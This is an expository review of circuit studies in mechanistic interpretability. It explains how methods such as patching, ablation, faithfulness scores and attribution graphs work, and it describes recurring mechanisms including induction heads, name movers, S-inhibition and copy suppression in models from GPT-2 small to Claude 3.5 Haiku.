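# Recurring mechanisms and general lessons in circuit studies of language models

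## What a circuit study is, and the studies compared here

In a circuit study, researchers pick one behaviour of a language model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers, and try to find the internal parts that produce it and work out what each part does. The circuit is this small set of parts and the connections between them. Circuit studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers reverse-engineer trained neural networks, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to its source code.

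Since 2022 researchers have traced dozens of behaviours in this way, mostly by hand. They chose the task, ran the interventions and named the role of each component. Each account covers one behaviour, usually in one model and on one narrow family of prompts, and researchers often measured success differently. So it is not obvious what the accounts have in common. If the same few mechanisms recur, lessons from a small model on a toy task may carry over to models whose circuits nobody has traced. Otherwise, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), every model and every task will need a separate effort.

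### Inside a transformer

All the models discussed here are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

Between input and output the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Much of the vocabulary for what happens to that vector comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer then has an attention step and an MLP step, and both read the vector and add their output to it:

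residual stream after layer *i* = residual stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Earlier contributions stay in it unless a later component writes their opposite, so a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 3 wrote. Apart from a final normalisation step, the logits are a linear function of the stream, so a researcher can estimate how much each component contributed directly to a given token's score.

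Attention heads move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small, the model in many of the early studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Each head has two separable parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") compares a vector at the current position with a vector at each position up to that point to determine how strongly the head attends to each of them. The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to and how it writes that into the stream at the current position. A study can therefore explain why a head attends to a position without explaining what it copies from there, or the reverse.

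MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) work within a single position. Each one expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them and projects the result back down. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding these blocks and studied models without them. Later authors also often concentrated on heads, so heads may seem more important than they are partly because they have been studied more.

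The smallest well-understood circuit needs only two heads. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", split into tokens as shown. A model with this circuit continues the text with "urs". First, a previous-token head writes at the position of "urs" that the token before it was "D". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "D" uses this information to attend to "urs" and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected if the induction head depends on what the previous-token head has written.

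Most studies measure a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the score of the right token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right token about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. A third token might still outscore both, because the logit difference compares only those two.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

One way researchers test whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative: zero, an average, or the value from another prompt. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried zero and got noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the usual average, so they switched to averages. In their task, one of two names occurs twice in each sentence, so they averaged over sentences of the same form with three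 unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. What an ablation removes always depends on the baseline used as the replacement, and a different baseline can give a different circuit.

Activation patching restores information instead of removing it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the internal values, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the researcher repeats the corrupted prompt but copies in one component's stored value from the clean run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carried information that matters for the answer.

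The results depend on how the prompt is corrupted and how the effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping one name for another with adding random noise to the name, and the two methods identified different sets of heads. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters. They also found that raw probability can miss components that work against the right answer, which is one reason they recommend the logit difference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the study is about preferring the correct name to a random name, which is not quite the same as producing the correct name.

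Ordinary patching also mixes direct and indirect effects, since a head may change the answer only by changing what a later head does. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. They pick a sender head and a receiver, which may be a later head's query, key or value input, or the final output. They run the model on the original prompt with every head frozen at its normal value, except the sender, which gets its value from a different prompt, and they record the receiver's resulting value. They then run the original prompt again with only the receiver set to that recorded value. The shift in logit difference measures how much the route from sender to receiver matters.

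Once the researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour is left. This is faithfulness, and the most common formula today is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit running alone, "full" is the untouched model and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4.0, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty model, and 1 means it matches the full model's logit difference. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, because it can then score higher than the full model.

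Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this ratio in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Mueller and colleagues adopted it for their benchmark, but other papers measure faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues reported a plain difference between model and circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues add that people use faithfulness for two purposes that can conflict: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding every part that affects it, including those that hurt performance. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

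A circuit that scores higher can also be harder to read. To make their circuit for matching verbs to subjects across a relative clause small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues cut it to 86 nodes, and the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Nearly every later author builds on or argues with the study by Wang and colleagues. Their task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling the slots with different names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The model can still output some other word, though. The average probability of the right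 name was 49%, and when Mueller and colleagues checked what the model generated on their own version of the dataset, it was correct 92% of the time.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads do something close to this. They found the heads by working backwards from the output, but the circuit is easier to follow forwards.

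At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write the information that this token has already occurred, and where. Four induction heads reach a similar result indirectly. Two previous-token heads have written information about the first "John" onto the word after it ("went"), and the induction heads attend to that word. In the two-head circuit described earlier, an induction head copies the token it finds. Here its output indicates the position of the first "John" instead, and Wang and colleagues did not establish how it does this. This description is slightly simplified, since one of the duplicate-token heads and two of the induction heads have blurry attention patterns and are labeled "fuzzy".

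The next step happens at the last word of the prompt, "to", where the model has to produce its answer. Four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend mainly to the second "John". What they write goes into the queries of later heads and stops those heads from attending to "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in this output, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position. To do so they patched in values from sentences in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way. The resulting logit differences fit a simple sum quite well:

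logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as +1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. The position signal evidently matters more than the name signal. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, and the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary" before.

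In the final step, three name-mover heads copy the name they attend to into the output. They also act at the last position, where they put on average 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues ran names through the heads' OV parts one at a time and checked whether each name was among the top five output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

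That accounts for 16 heads. Two more, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the scores of those names. The remaining eight are backup name movers, which mostly matter once the regular ones are ablated.

When all other attention heads were ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. That gap is 13% of the model's value, so later papers usually quote a figure of 87%. This figure would equal the ratio defined above only if the fully ablated model scored exactly zero. A smaller circuit, without the negative, backup and fuzzy heads, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. A high faithfulness score is therefore evidently not enough to show that a circuit is complete.

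Wang and colleagues knew this and added a harder test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike when the same heads are ablated in both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But an automated search for the worst cases found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole effect, so the circuit clearly leaves out some of what the model does on this task.

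The account yielded a prediction that held up. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of cases in which the wrong name scored higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead did not have this effect. The authors concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

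Two limits of the study matter for everything built on it. It explains only the attention heads, although the model can't do the task when all MLP blocks after the first are removed, and it establishes the circuit only for those 15 templates. Researchers still use the task, partly because they can compare their results with so much earlier work. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses GPT-2 small and IOI to look for internal signs that the model is about to get a prompt wrong.

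### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A head that moves names in IOI sentences may do something unrelated in other text, and single neurons often respond to several things with no evident connection. Many researchers have therefore looked for finer units called features, which are directions or learned units in a model's activity that tend to represent one recognisable thing. A circuit originally meant a set of connected features, before studies like the one on IOI widened the term to cover whole components.

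In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the version that Anthropic has applied to its own models. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the MLP blocks that imitates their output using only a few of its many features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, a map of which active features raised or lowered which others between the input tokens and the answer. Two simplifications make this possible. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the original model produced, so that influence between features is linear and easy to add up. And wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce the MLP output, they supply the missing amount with an error node, which has no inputs and no interpretation.

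Both simplifications have drawbacks. With attention fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but can't show why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for the answer "Sally" essentially shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier, which leaves out the induction mechanism. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to break attention scores down by pairs of features, and this recovered much of the missing explanation for this prompt.

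The error nodes guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on the prompt being studied, but not that it computes that output in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the real model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

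It is again an open question whether circuit studies need learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured neurons inside the MLP block, before its final projection, whereas earlier comparisons had used the block's output. With this change and a better method of scoring importance, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reached near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, roughly matching learned features. Neurons are already part of the model, so this approach needs no extra training and leaves no error nodes.

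### The studies

The following studies recur throughout the comparison. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied prompts that give the year a war began and leave the model to complete the year it ended, which should be later. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* returned to that task with cross-layer transcoders, because the known circuit relies heavily on MLP blocks. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) traced how a small model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's docstring. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT-2 medium for the colour of one object in a list and compared the circuit with the IOI circuit.

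Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each. Yao and Prakash (2024) report in *Circuit Discovery* that the study found 45 heads that explained about 80% of the scores of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic at the level of single neurons.

| Study | Year | Model | Task | Unit of analysis |
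|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | 2021 | Two-layer models without MLP blocks | Induction: continuing a repeated sequence | Attention heads |
| Wang and colleagues | 2022 | GPT-2 small | Indirect object identification | Attention heads |
| Hanna, Liu and Variengien | 2023 | GPT-2 small | Greater-than, with years | Attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | 2023 | Four-layer model without MLP blocks | Argument names in Python docstrings | Attention heads |
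| Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick | 2023 | GPT-2 medium | Colour of an object in a list | Attention heads |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 2023 | Chinchilla 70B | Multiple-choice questions | Mainly attention heads |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 2024 | Llama 3 8B and others | Arithmetic, including addition | MLP neurons |
| Lindsey and colleagues | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two-step facts, rhyming, addition and others | Transcoder features |
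| Arora and colleagues | 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Subject–verb agreement, state capitals | MLP neurons |

The rows up to 2023 cover studies of toy models, the GPT-2 family from 2019 and Chinchilla from 2022. These studies now matter more for the mechanisms they found than for the models themselves. The choice of tasks partly reflects what those models could do. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small did well on IOI but got only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and none of the additions right, so researchers could not have studied an addition circuit in it. Mueller and colleagues also warn that a model this small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones.

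The models in the last three rows are the closest to those people use. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model in the table that was being sold as a current product when researchers studied it. But Anthropic released it in October 2024, and the table includes no newer model.

The change in the last column complicates any comparison, because a head that moves names and a feature that represents Texas are different kinds of object, and findings about one don't translate directly to the other. Studies of different kinds of object still sometimes agree. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, and found parallel paths, some for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. They concluded that this broadly matches what Nikankin and colleagues had found with neurons in other models.

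## Attention heads that move information to the answer position

A mover head is an attention head that copies information from an earlier token to the position where the model predicts the answer. In the IOI circuit, three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the last word of the prompt. Researchers have found heads that do much the same job in circuits for code, multiple-choice questions and repeated text, though usually under other names.

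### Fetching and copying

Suppose a head acts at position q, the last token of the prompt, and k is any position up to q. The residual stream vectors at these positions are x_q and x_k. The head computes an attention score for each k:

score(q, k) = x_q W_QK x_kᵀ / √d

Here W_QK is the matrix for the head's QK part, and d is the number of dimensions in its queries and keys. Softmax turns the scores into weights A(q, k) that add up to 1. With W_OV, the matrix for its OV part, the head then adds this vector to the residual stream at q:

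output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) x_k W_OV

Multiplying an attention head's output by the unembedding matrix U, which converts residual stream vectors to logits, gives the head's direct effect on every token's logit, ignoring the final normalisation.

For the head to work as a mover, earlier components must write something into x_q or x_k that makes the attention score high at the right token. W_OV must then carry that token's identity in a form that U converts into a higher logit for the same token. When a name mover puts 0.59 of its attention on "Mary", the last position receives 59% of the vector it would get from full attention to "Mary".

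The copying step is easy to check, because it doesn't depend on where the head attends. The researcher passes a token's embedding through W_OV and U and checks whether the same token ranks near the top. Doing this for the whole vocabulary gives a matrix M = E W_OV U, where E contains the embeddings. M has a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each token whose score might change. In a copying head, the large entries lie on the diagonal. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on the name movers, starting from the residual stream after the first MLP block instead of the raw embedding.

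A test on a head's weights might not reflect what the head does in real text. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, checked this for 20 operations, including copying, in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weight-based scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the heads' actual outputs for copying names, and about 0.75 for copying in general. In one of the models, removing the heads that scored highest for name copying reduced accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads left it at 100%.

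### Four cases

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines **induction heads** by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where a head can't rely on which words usually follow each other. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). It can find the right position because a previous-token head has recorded in x_k, the residual stream at the attended position, which token came before. The query therefore only needs to contain the current token. Olsson and colleagues also argue that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence is causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones.

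In IOI, the name movers seem to select a name almost entirely through the query. Wang and colleagues argue that the key at "Mary" probably contains little about the task, because the name comes so early in the sentence. The S-inhibition heads write into x_q and so lower the scores at "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four of these heads to the movers' queries, attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". They also found that the more a mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

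**Argument movers.** Heimersheim and Janiak's four-layer model completes Python docstrings. In their example, a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and the docstring lists them one per line, each after the word "param". After the third "param", the model should write "files". They added more argument names to the function definition so that shortcuts such as counting lines would fail. The model then chose the correct argument 56% of the time.

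Two heads, one after the other, carry "size" from its place in the definition to the next argument, "files", which marks "files" as the argument that follows "size". An induction head brings "size" from the docstring's second line to the last token. Two argument movers then match the "size" in their query with the "size" recorded at "files", attend there and copy "files". The match is loose, since they attend to all the argument names in the definition and only about twice as strongly to the right one.

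The evidence for copying here comes from patching. Heimersheim and Janiak ran the model with a different word in place of "files", then put the movers' outputs from that run into the original run, which reduced the preference for "files". When they patched every head outside a circuit of eight heads in this way, the model was right 42% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

**Correct-letter heads.** Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla 70B matches the correct answer in a multiple-choice question with its letter. Smaller models lack this ability. The 7B version scored 32% when graded on the text of its answers but 26% when graded on the letters, where guessing gives 25%. In the 70B model, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks account for most of the direct effect on the answer letters.

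The correct-letter heads attend from the last token to the label of the right option, such as "C", and raise that label's logit. Chinchilla processes text from left to right, so its activations at a label can't contain information about the option text that follows. Other heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of the right option and pass information into the correct-letter heads' queries. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the query then represents "the Nth item", and that each label's key represents its place in the list.

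To test whether the heads identify each label by its place in the list, the researchers first reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. They then replaced the labels ABCD with random capitals such as OEBP, and the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by loss. The three dimensions therefore encode partly a label's place in the list and partly something specific to the letters A to D. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads barely attended to the labels, but Chinchilla did badly on that format anyway.

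### The same copying in different algorithms

| Head | In the query | In the key at the source | What the head copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | The current token | The token before the source | The source token |
| Name mover | Signals against the repeated name and its position | Probably little beyond the name | A name |
| Argument mover | The argument named on the previous line | The argument before the source | An argument name |
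| Correct-letter head | The place of the right option in the list | The label's own place in the list | A letter |

The last column is much the same in every row, but the two middle columns differ enough that heads with the same copying behaviour can belong to opposite algorithms. In the IOI sentence, an induction head at the second "John" attends to "went", the word after the first "John", and would ordinarily raise the score of "went". A name mover at the end of the sentence attends to "Mary" rather than "John" and raises the score of "Mary". The induction head uses the repetition to find its source, while the name mover uses it to rule one out. The copying test can't distinguish the two heads because it leaves out the QK part.

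Even heads of the same family can match on different things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting heads, describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that extends induction to rhyme. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The strongest match is between a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would.

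Heads also differ in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. The two kinds work in parallel. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Some heads change the information they move instead of copying it. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), and found heads that read features for "small" and write features for "large". When they suppressed the "opposite" features in these heads' queries, the model began to offer synonyms such as "faible".

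### Why a head attends where it does

Researchers can tell fairly directly from a head's weights whether it copies information, but it is harder to explain why it attends to one position rather than another. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this their biggest remaining question in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic in 2025. They tried to rebuild a head's attention pattern from learned pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key, where each feature could interact only with its partner. With one-dimensional features, they couldn't match the pattern closely while keeping few features active. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many other features they added. Some of these induction features matched surnames, or syllables beginning with C or K.

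A single attention head may be the wrong unit of analysis. Jermyn and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could combine attention patterns from several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A head that appears to move information to the answer position may therefore perform only part of a computation shared by several heads.

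Kamath and colleagues take the attention score apart with features that they have already learned from the residual stream. The score is linear in x_q and linear in x_k. If both vectors are sums of features, with activations a_i and b_j and directions f_i and g_j, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i W_QK g_jᵀ) / √d + remaining terms

The remaining terms cover biases and whatever the features fail to reproduce. Sorting the pairs by size shows which ones made the head attend to a position.

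In the "Aunt Sally" example from the previous section, the heads that fetch "Sally" combine two partial rules, attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The heads that act as the previous-token head depend on content as well as position, matching first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." For "Aunt Mary Sue", the literal induction match between "Mary" and "token after Mary" contributes to the attention score separately from the match on aunts and uncles. The simple two-head mechanism is therefore at most one of several reasons why these heads attend where they do.

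The method also allows a comparison with Chinchilla. On a multiple-choice question whose right answer was B, Haiku's heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer by suppressing these features on option B and injecting them into another option. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads instead match positions in a list. The two accounts may still be similar, because Chinchilla's content gatherers also attend to the text of the right option, and Lieberum and colleagues didn't work out in detail how these heads find it.

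Luger and colleagues later studied Haiku's answer-selection head on ordinary text. The head also acts in dialogue and sentiment classification. It copies in every setting, but different features mark the relevant content in each. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

A list of feature pairs explains a single attention score, but how much a head attends to a token depends on how that token's score compares with the scores at all other positions. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can see these negative terms but have to look for the important ones by hand. This is a serious gap, since the name movers attend to "Mary" for this reason.

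Attributions for single examples can also suggest a rule that is too broad. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Two other recent methods look for low-dimensional parts of the residual stream instead of learned features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify signals that components write at a token and that cause a later head to attend to that token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into subspaces for particular features, such as semantic categories. Its method can also measure how much of an attention score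 these features leave unexplained.

### Induction in protein models

Protein language models work on sequences of amino acids instead of words. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two of these models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with mutations. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy and had the model fill it in. Both models were right at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79% when up to half of the positions differed.

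In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 heads consistently mattered for the mutated repeats. Of these, 99 attend to positions at a fixed distance, 43 favour particular amino acids, and the remaining seven are induction heads. The induction heads attend from the gap to the matching position in the other copy and copy the amino acid there. In the middle layers, they are the first group of components to raise the score of the right answer.

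The marking works differently in ESM-3 than in text models. ESM-3 has access to both sides of the gap, so heads that attend at many distances before and after it help line up the two copies. MLP neurons also respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, which probably helps the model match copies that have mutated. The circuit for mutated repeats also worked on identical ones, but the circuits for identical repeats only partly worked on mutated ones.

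Pomerants and colleagues grouped the heads using measures chosen beforehand, including an induction score, which made them more likely to find a familiar kind of head. But they had selected the 149 heads by their effect on the answer, without using that score. The result suggests that induction needs neither human language nor left-to-right prediction. Because these models are also transformers, the effects of training and architecture can't be separated here.

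### Whether every attention head is a mover

Every attention head, trained or untrained, adds up vectors from the positions it attends to, as the formula for output(q) shows. When Lieberum and colleagues wrote pseudocode for the correct-letter heads, they conceded that the result was "essentially a recapitulation of the standard attention mechanism", with names for the queries, keys and values. If "mover" means only a head that adds up vectors in this way, finding movers in many circuits shows only that transformers use attention.

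Copying is a stronger claim, because a head with random weights has no tendency to raise the logit of the token it attends to. The average head in GPT-2 small usually fails the copying test for names. Elhelo and Geva count a head as performing an operation if it does so for at least 15% of their test pairs, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

Among trained heads, however, copying is common. Elhage and colleagues estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy to a significant degree. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) measured prefix matching and copying separately in OPT-66B. Only a small set of heads scored high on prefix matching, while considerably more could copy, including some that hardly mattered for any of the tasks tested.

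The training data probably explain much of why copying heads recur across circuits. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports training a model without rewarding it for tokens that an induction head could predict, meaning those where an earlier matching pair of tokens gives the right continuation. These made up 31.7% of the training tokens. Because copying predicts so much text, training is likely to produce copying heads, so finding one in a new circuit is only weak evidence that the circuit works like the one for IOI. A head that also chooses its source by the same rule would be much better evidence.

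## Components that push an answer down

Mover heads raise the score of the token they copy. Other components make a token less likely, through two different mechanisms. Inhibition stops a later attention head from attending to the token, so the head doesn't copy it. Suppression writes an output that directly lowers the token's logit. The IOI circuit contains both, and people often confuse them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, for example, describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong name.

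### Inhibition and suppression in the IOI circuit

In the sentence about Mary and John, a name mover raises John's logit in proportion to its attention to "John", and the S-inhibition heads reduce that attention. Reducing it to zero would only stop the name mover from raising John's logit. But much of the lost attention goes to "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads also raise the logit of the correct name. A suppressing head lowers a logit directly, without relying on a later head.

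Wang and colleagues found four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer.head, both counted from zero). On average, these heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Their position signal has more effect than their name signal when the two conflict. Reversing the position signal while keeping the name signal correct lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

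The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two "Johns" rather than their absolute positions. When Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). The signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in those heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The name signal presumably takes another route, perhaps directly from the second "John". Wang and colleagues did not determine why the S-inhibition heads attend to that token.

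The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, suppress the answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated their copying test with the sign of the OV part flipped, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

Confusing the two mechanisms gets the direction of the effect wrong. S-inhibition works against "John", so removing it hurts the model's performance on IOI. The negative name movers mostly work against "Mary", so removing their direct contribution raises the logit difference. The division between the two groups isn't exact, though, because some S-inhibition heads directly favoured "Mary" over "John" after Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers.

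### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Why would a model contain heads that lower the right answer? Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads help it hedge against confident mistakes. To find out, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web text used to train GPT-2. They concluded that the head mostly does one thing, in three steps:

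1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to that earlier appearance.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score, though not by enough to change the model's answer. The head's attention depends on that prediction. When McDougall and colleagues replaced what the head receives from the name movers with values from sentences containing three unrelated names, the head attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John".

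Two conditions on the head's weights have to hold for this account to be right. Let Ê contain the embedding of each token after the first MLP block, and let U be the unembedding matrix, as before. The relevant matrices are

attention: Uᵀ W_QK Êᵀ  effect on logits: Ê W_OV U

In the first matrix, each row stands for a token that the model is predicting and each column for a token in the text. If the head attends to the predicted token, the largest entry in each row should lie on the diagonal, and it did for 95.72% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this result could also arise if the head matched any token with itself. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Ê on both sides, and the match was much weaker.

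The second matrix is the one used to test for copying, but for a head that suppresses tokens, the diagonal should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative. On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The head also suppresses close relatives of the token it attends to, such as "prison" when the text contains "prisons".

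### One sentence with numbers

In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanied the paper, GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war" when head 10.7 is ablated. The post doesn't give the logits, so the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that, without head 10.7, the model gives "love" a probability of 44%, "war" 27% and all other tokens together 29%. The head puts 0.6 of its attention on "love", and full attention would lower love's logit by 2.5. It therefore subtracts 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, if we ignore the final normalisation. This multiplies love's weight by e^−1.5, or about 0.22, and softmax then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

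| Next token | Without the head | Weight after suppression | With the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | 44% | 0.44 × 0.22 ≈ 0.10 | 15% |
| "war" | 27% | 0.27 | 41% |
| All others | 29% | 0.29 | 44% |

The head has written nothing in favour of "war". It becomes the top answer because its strongest rival has lost weight.

### How much of the head this explains

A head can satisfy both weight conditions and still do a lot of other things in real text. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything from the head except copy suppression. For each token the head attends to, they kept only the part of its output that lowers that same token's logit. They also kept only the contributions from the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the others with averages. They then compared this reduced head with one whose direct effect they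 had ablated completely:

share explained = 1 − D(reduced) / D(ablated)

D is the average KL divergence from the original model's output, so the share is 1 if the reduced head leaves the output unchanged. The share was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where ablating the head changed the output most.

That figure depends on the measure, and is 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss at each token. McDougall and colleagues also treated other heads in the last three layers the same way, and many scored above 50% on the original measure, although none scored as high as head 10.7. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head suppresses copying.

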